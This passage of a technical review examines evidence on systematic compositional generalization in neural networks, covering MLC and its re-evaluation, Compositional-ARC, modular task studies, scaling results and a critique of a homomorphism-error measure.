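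With three movements in a row, however, 17.8% of the model's answers in one run were correct and 88.8% matched the result of a training sequence. These figures total 106.6%, so at least 6.6% of the answers were both. In those cases, the three-movement task had the same result as a shorter one from training, as "up, down, up" has the same result as "up". The study did not separate these cases from the rest. It could do so by checking each task's correct answer against the results of training sequences, as it already does with the model's answers.

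### Frontier models and ARC-AGI

*COGITAO* also includes a small test of large language models, which received five worked examples in the prompt. When the transformations were named in plain English, Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of 50 problems if the examples included the required combination of transformations. It solved 14 of 50 when the combination was new, and 24 of 50 when the new sequence was also longer than any in the examples. A combination missing from the prompt may still have been in the model's pretraining data, so it is less certain to be new to the model than it was for the small Transformers.

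The same caution applies to ARC-AGI, the series of abstract puzzle tests that inspired COGITAO's grids. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026, the best competition entry had scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on the interactive ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup. The setup makes a large difference. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an earlier version of the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another competition entry, which scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2. Its agents use a pretrained language model with 176 billion parameters to write and test programs for each puzzle.

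These scores show that current systems can solve unseen puzzles. They do not measure systematicity, because nobody withheld particular combinations of operations from the systems' training. A hidden puzzle can therefore combine operations that the systems have already seen together.

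## Tasks inferred from a few examples

In SCAN, "twice" always means the same thing, so a model can learn its meaning once. Other tests change the rules from one problem to the next, so the model must infer the rules from a few examples in its input and then combine them. Small Transformers trained on many thousands of these problems have done about as well as people on one such test. However, a re-evaluation from November 2026 found that these models can answer both parts of a question correctly and still get the whole wrong. In a related experiment with numbers instead of words, a Transformer's internal vectors showed which parts made up a new task, but the model could not carry out the task.

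### Learning made-up languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a Transformer on many tiny artificial languages. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). Meta-learning means learning how to learn, in this case how to pick up a new language from a few examples. Each language comes in an episode with up to 14 study examples, which pair an instruction with its correct output, and ten queries for the model to answer. The outputs are rows of coloured circles.

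In the episode that Lake and Baroni also gave to people, four words each stand for one colour. For example, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. Three other words are functions:

| Word | What it does | Example | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| fep | repeats the colour before it three times | dax fep | RED RED RED |
| blicket | puts the second colour between two copies of the first | wif blicket dax | GREEN RED GREEN |
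| kiki | swaps the outputs of the parts before and after it | dax kiki lug | BLUE RED |

Some queries combine these functions. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", the learner must work out "wif blicket dax" first and then put BLUE in front of the result, which gives BLUE GREEN RED GREEN.

The model is an ordinary encoder-decoder Transformer with about 1.4 million weights. It takes the query and all the study examples as input and generates the answer. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own random grammar. "Dax" might be a colour in one episode and a function in the next, so memorizing its meaning doesn't help. They also trained the model to reproduce the outputs of the study examples. During testing its weights stay fixed, so its only information about a new language comes from the examples in its input.

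Twenty-five people gave the correct output for 80.7% of the queries. Lake and Baroni compared them with the most systematic of ten trained models, which scored 82.4% when it sampled answers according to their probabilities and 100% when it always gave its best answer. On queries with longer outputs than any study example, people scored 72.5% and the model 77.8%.

The model's 82.4% is close to the human score partly because Lake and Baroni trained it to make human mistakes. They replaced some of the correct answers in training with typical errors, such as translating every word into exactly one colour, at about the rate people made them. The 100% score is therefore better evidence of systematicity, though it comes from one grammar and ten queries. A symbolic model with the correct grammar and the same human biases built in predicted people's answers about as well as this model did.

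Lake and Baroni also adapted the method to SCAN and COGS by shuffling the meanings of words between episodes. The error rate fell from 99.27% to 0.22% on SCAN's "add jump" split, and from 6.08% to 0.87% on COGS's 18 lexical cases. Every answer was still wrong on SCAN's length split and COGS's three structural cases. They concluded that the method works only when a new episode resembles the training episodes, though its queries can differ from its study examples.

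### What the average score hid

Lake and Baroni presented their results as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge to neural networks, but others soon disputed this. Woydt and Wüst (2025) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that such models succeed, if at all, only under a very narrow definition of meta-learning. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) found in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that the model has difficulty learning rules that differ even slightly from those in its training.

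The most detailed re-evaluation is Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues' *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (November 2026). They trained their own copy of the Transformer and a recurrent network, and also tested three models that Lake and Baroni had released. Their Transformer got 95.2% of new queries right across 200 validation episodes.

Accuracy varied widely between episodes and also depended on the kind of function. In one episode, all five models got only 37% to 42% right. The Transformer scored over 99% on queries whose main function applies to a single word before it, but 74.0% on queries whose main function takes phrases of any length on both sides. The average is high because most queries are of the easier kinds.

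The validation grammars were also less new than they seemed. In 178 of the 200, the three functions had the same combination of forms as in some training grammar, with different words and colours. Another 21 combined forms from the training grammars in a new way, and only one contained a form that did not appear in training.

Willkomm and colleagues then built tests that changed one property at a time. As instructions grew from two words to eight, the longest in training, the Transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%, and at nine words it was 16.3%. Lake and Baroni's own condition predicts the drop at nine words, but the earlier decline happened within the trained range. Long instructions were rare in training, though, where 69% of queries had two to four words.

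Each rule pairs a pattern for the instruction with a pattern for the output. When both patterns were familiar but had never occurred together, the Transformer scored 95%, about the same as on familiar pairings. When a rule had a property that no training rule had, such as a third argument or an argument that it ignores, scores were 13% to 45% across the Transformer and the recurrent network, even though the study examples demonstrated these rules just as often. For some of these rules, the Transformer could not reliably reproduce the demonstrations, so not every low score is a failure to generalize from the demonstrations.

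Every colour word in training stood for exactly one colour. In one test, "dax" meant BLUE YELLOW, but the study examples used it only inside longer instructions. The models could reproduce all these examples and still give a single colour for "dax" on its own. They never gave the correct two-colour answer to such a query.

The strongest evidence against systematicity comes from two functions, f and g, that each join the outputs of the parts on either side. The function f reverses the order of the two outputs, and g keeps it. The study examples included each function alone and both together in either order, "f ... g" and "g ... f". They contained enough information to tell which function splits an instruction first.

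Suppose that f reverses the order of its two arguments, that g keeps their order and is applied before f, and that "dax", "wif", "lug" and "zup" mean red, green, blue and yellow. The correct answer to "dax f wif g lug f zup" is YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED. The Transformer got 0% of such queries right. About 80% of its answers treated all three functions as f, which here gives YELLOW BLUE GREEN RED. It scored 100% on equally long queries that contained f three times, so length was not the problem. When the researchers posed the inner and outer steps as separate queries, it got both right 98.8% of the time.

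Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the models recombine rather than compose, meaning that they put new words into structures seen in training and do not infer rules that they could apply elsewhere. This explains why new pairings of familiar patterns were easy and a single new property was hard. It may also explain why Lake and Baroni reported some success with rules missing from training.

The test with f and g covers only one pair of functions, and more than three quarters of training queries applied at most one function. More practice with nested functions might therefore help, as variety did on SCAN and COGS. Willkomm and colleagues expect that practising the failed combination would only make one more structure familiar. They propose training on a wider range of grammars to find out whether the same combination still fails or different ones fail instead.

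Lake and Baroni seem not to have published a reply. In their 2023 paper, they anticipated the failures on longer sequences and unpractised rules, but not the failure with f and g, where the lengths and both rules were familiar. The re-evaluation doesn't refute their comparison with people, because nobody has tested people on the new queries.

### Transformations of shapes on a grid

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied MLC to pictures. Each problem uses 10 × 10 grids containing one or two coloured objects, which can be moved, rotated, reflected, extended or recoloured. What happens to an object depends on its shape, its colour and whether a certain other object is present.

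In one episode, a particular shape means "rotate clockwise", a particular colour means "move right" and the presence of a second object means "extend to the left". Six study examples show one clue at a time, and six show two together. The query shows all three clues, so the model must apply all three transformations. The clues change meaning between episodes, and the test episodes require three-transformation combinations that did not appear in the training queries.

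The model is again a small encoder-decoder Transformer, with 5.7 million weights, trained on 82,908 episodes. Mondorf and colleagues compared it with larger models on this test and on an easier one, where the three study examples already show the full combination. A dash means they did not run the test.

| Model | Full combination shown | Only simpler examples shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
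| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| Model from the winning ARC Prize 2024 entry | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| The same model, trained further on the study examples | – | 78.2% |
| Small Transformer with MLC | 99.9% | 78.3% |

The small Transformer averaged 86.7% on the harder test over four splits. It scored 88.1% on a version with more directions and colours, so its success did not depend on using the narrowest set of transformations.

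The comparison with the general-purpose models is less informative because they first encountered the task in the prompt, whereas the small Transformer had been trained on it tens of thousands of times. The general-purpose models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are poor evidence of what current models can do.

The small Transformer did far better than those in *COGITAO*, which scored at most about 8% on sequences of three transformations. But the *COGITAO* test measured productivity, while Compositional-ARC tests systematicity, because its training includes other combinations of three transformations.

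The high score depended largely on the examples with two clues, which already combine two of the three transformations. Removing them lowered the average to 21.0%, with large differences between splits, while removing the single-clue examples lowered it only to 75.3%. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that combining three transformations at once is harder than adding one to a familiar pair. Willkomm and colleagues interpret the result as the same dependence on demonstrated combinations that they found with words.

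### Hidden modules

Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, tested separately whether a model can identify the parts of a new task and whether it can use them together. Their tasks have no words or pictures. In each task, the model has to predict a number y from a list of 16 numbers, x. The hidden rule is

y = aᵀσ(Wx), where W = z₁θ₁ + z₂θ₂ + ... + z₆θ₆

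Each θ is a module, a fixed table of weights that all tasks share. The six numbers z₁ to z₆ form the task code, which determines how much each module contributes. σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and a is a fixed list of weights that turns the result into a single number.

Each task code has only two entries above zero, so there are 15 pairs of modules. The researchers trained on 12 pairs and withheld (1, 4), (2, 5), and (3, 6), so every module still appeared in four training pairs. The model receives examples of x and y from one task, followed by a new x, but never the modules or the code. Since the answer is a single number, errors in writing out a sequence cannot affect the score.

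An ordinary Transformer learned the training tasks fairly well but failed on the withheld pairs. Yet a linear probe could recover the task code from its internal vectors even for those pairs. The probe was trained only on familiar pairs, so this is stronger evidence than the results from the BART probes that needed examples of the new structures. The Transformer had evidently identified the parts of the new task but could not use them to predict y.

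Kobayashi and colleagues also worked out how a simplified Transformer could do the whole task with one attention head per module. Head m computes θₘx and weights it by zₘ, the heads' outputs add up to Wx, and the rest of the layer applies σ and a. The ordinary Transformer could therefore express such a solution but had difficulty finding it during training.

They then changed the architecture so that the Transformer outputs a short code instead of y. A hypernetwork turns this code into the weights of a small network that computes y from x. This separates inferring the task from carrying it out, and the new model did well on the withheld pairs.

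Two further tests suggest that only the new model discovered the modules. On tasks with random weights unrelated to the modules, the ordinary Transformer had modest success and the new model failed completely, as one would expect if it relied on the modules. In the other test, training combined modules 1 to 3 only with each other, and modules 4 to 6 only with each other. This made the new model generalize much worse but barely affected the ordinary Transformer.

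The design closely mirrors the formula that generated the tasks, so its success is weak evidence that it would help with language or images, where nobody knows the modules. The researchers chose each model's settings by its score on withheld pairs. This should have helped both models, so the ordinary Transformer's failure is more convincing.

### When more data and larger networks are enough

Three of the same researchers later found that generalization on such tasks does not require a special architecture. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) mostly used multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks without attention. The network received x and a description of the task, and could handle new combinations well if it was large enough and had trained on enough tasks.

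The table shows three of the six kinds of description they tried, for tasks that combine up to three of 16 modules. All scores are R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

| Description of the task | Recovering the task code from the description | Recovering it from the network | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task code itself | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
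| Instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Examples of x and y | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the last row, a linear probe could recover the code from the network's internal vectors but not from the examples, so the network had turned the examples into a simpler representation of the task.

Redhardt and colleagues found that success depended on which tasks were in training:

- Every module has to appear.
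- No group of modules may appear only among themselves.
- No module may be very rare. It does no harm if a few modules are especially common.

The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. The researchers also proved that a multilayer perceptron can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, while memorizing every combination would take exponentially more. The proof does not show that training will find this efficient solution.

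Kobayashi and colleagues' training data met the first two conditions, and all six modules were equally common. But six modules form only 15 pairs, while 16 modules form 560 groups of three. This greater variety may explain why ordinary networks succeeded in the later study, especially since Redhardt and colleagues report that Transformers needed even less data than perceptrons. The studies also differ in network size and in how the model learns what the task is, so variety may not be the only reason.

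### Behaviour and representations

In the experiments by Redhardt and colleagues, networks did better on new tasks when a probe could recover the task code from them more accurately. Four image generators showed a similar but weaker pattern with prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". But a recoverable code is not enough for success, since Kobayashi and colleagues' Transformer had one and still failed.

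Vegner and colleagues explain such cases with a distinction from linguistics between competence (the underlying ability) and performance (what someone does). Systematic representations would be a competence, and systematic behaviour is the performance that researchers can measure.

A subject can pass a test without having the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. In one test of whether animals understand "same" and "different", some animals succeeded just by responding to how varied the items were. A child who does not search for a hidden toy may know where it is but have lost interest.

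A high score is evidence of systematic representations only if the task requires systematic behaviour. If Willkomm and colleagues are right, MLC's score of 95.2% is not such evidence, because most validation queries require only new words in structures the model has already practised.

If a task meets the condition and a model succeeds, Fodor and Pylyshyn's view implies that the model has systematic representations. A model that succeeded without such representations would answer their challenge. So far, good behaviour alone cannot show whether a model has them, so researchers have to examine the network's internal workings. Willkomm and colleagues say that for MLC this would mean recovering a whole grammar from the network and showing that it accounts for the model's answers. Existing analyses cover only single tasks, such as applying one function.

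A failure is also ambiguous, because a model may have systematic representations but be unable to use them, as with the notation in COGS. This seems true of Kobayashi and colleagues' Transformer, whose task code is recoverable. But Fodor and Pylyshyn also required processing to depend on the structure of the representations, and the tests with random weights and separated modules suggest that the Transformer's processing did not. The parallel vectors in the CLEVR study come closer to meeting this requirement, because the same change turns a cylinder into a cube for many colours, but they only correlate with success.

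### Homomorphism error

An and Du (2026) try to score representations directly in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves an operation. Logarithms are an example, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Similarly, if a model represents language compositionally, we should be able to calculate its vector for "jump twice" from its vectors for "jump" and "twice".

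The homomorphism error measures how far a model is from this ideal:

HE = average of d(Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂), Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂))

Φ(e) is the model's vector for an expression e, and e₁ ∘ e₂ is the expression formed by combining e₁ and e₂. The researchers train a small function, ⋆, to predict the combined expression's vector from the vectors of its parts, and d is the squared distance between the predicted and actual vectors. An error of zero would mean that the vectors of the parts always determine the vector of the combined expression.

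An and Du trained small decoder-only Transformers on commands similar to SCAN's, such as "look then walk", and added meaningless words such as "foo" to the training commands. As the number of these words rose from 0 to 15, the error for phrases like "jump twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on new commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to these results had an R² of 0.73. Adding the error to the training objective improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.023).

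The accuracy figures mainly concern productivity, because these models were trained on commands with up to two verbs and tested on commands with five to 12. The figures also span a narrow range of about five percentage points.

A more serious problem is how An and Du define the combined vector. They take the average of the two words' vectors within the phrase:

h(jump twice) = ½ [h(jump) + h(twice)]

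The function ⋆ takes these same two vectors as input, so it can predict the combined vector perfectly by averaging them, whatever the model has learned about "twice". Any remaining error may reflect how well the researchers trained ⋆, or the size of the vectors, since shrinking them all also reduces the squared distance. The measure therefore cannot distinguish a compositional representation from any other, though the extra training objective may still have helped the model for some other reason.

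A better version would take the vector for "jump" from the one-word command "jump", and the combined vector from the model's processing of "jump twice". The researchers could then train ⋆ on some verbs and test it on others. Low error on the new verbs would be evidence that "twice" changes the model's vectors in the same way whichever verb it follows.
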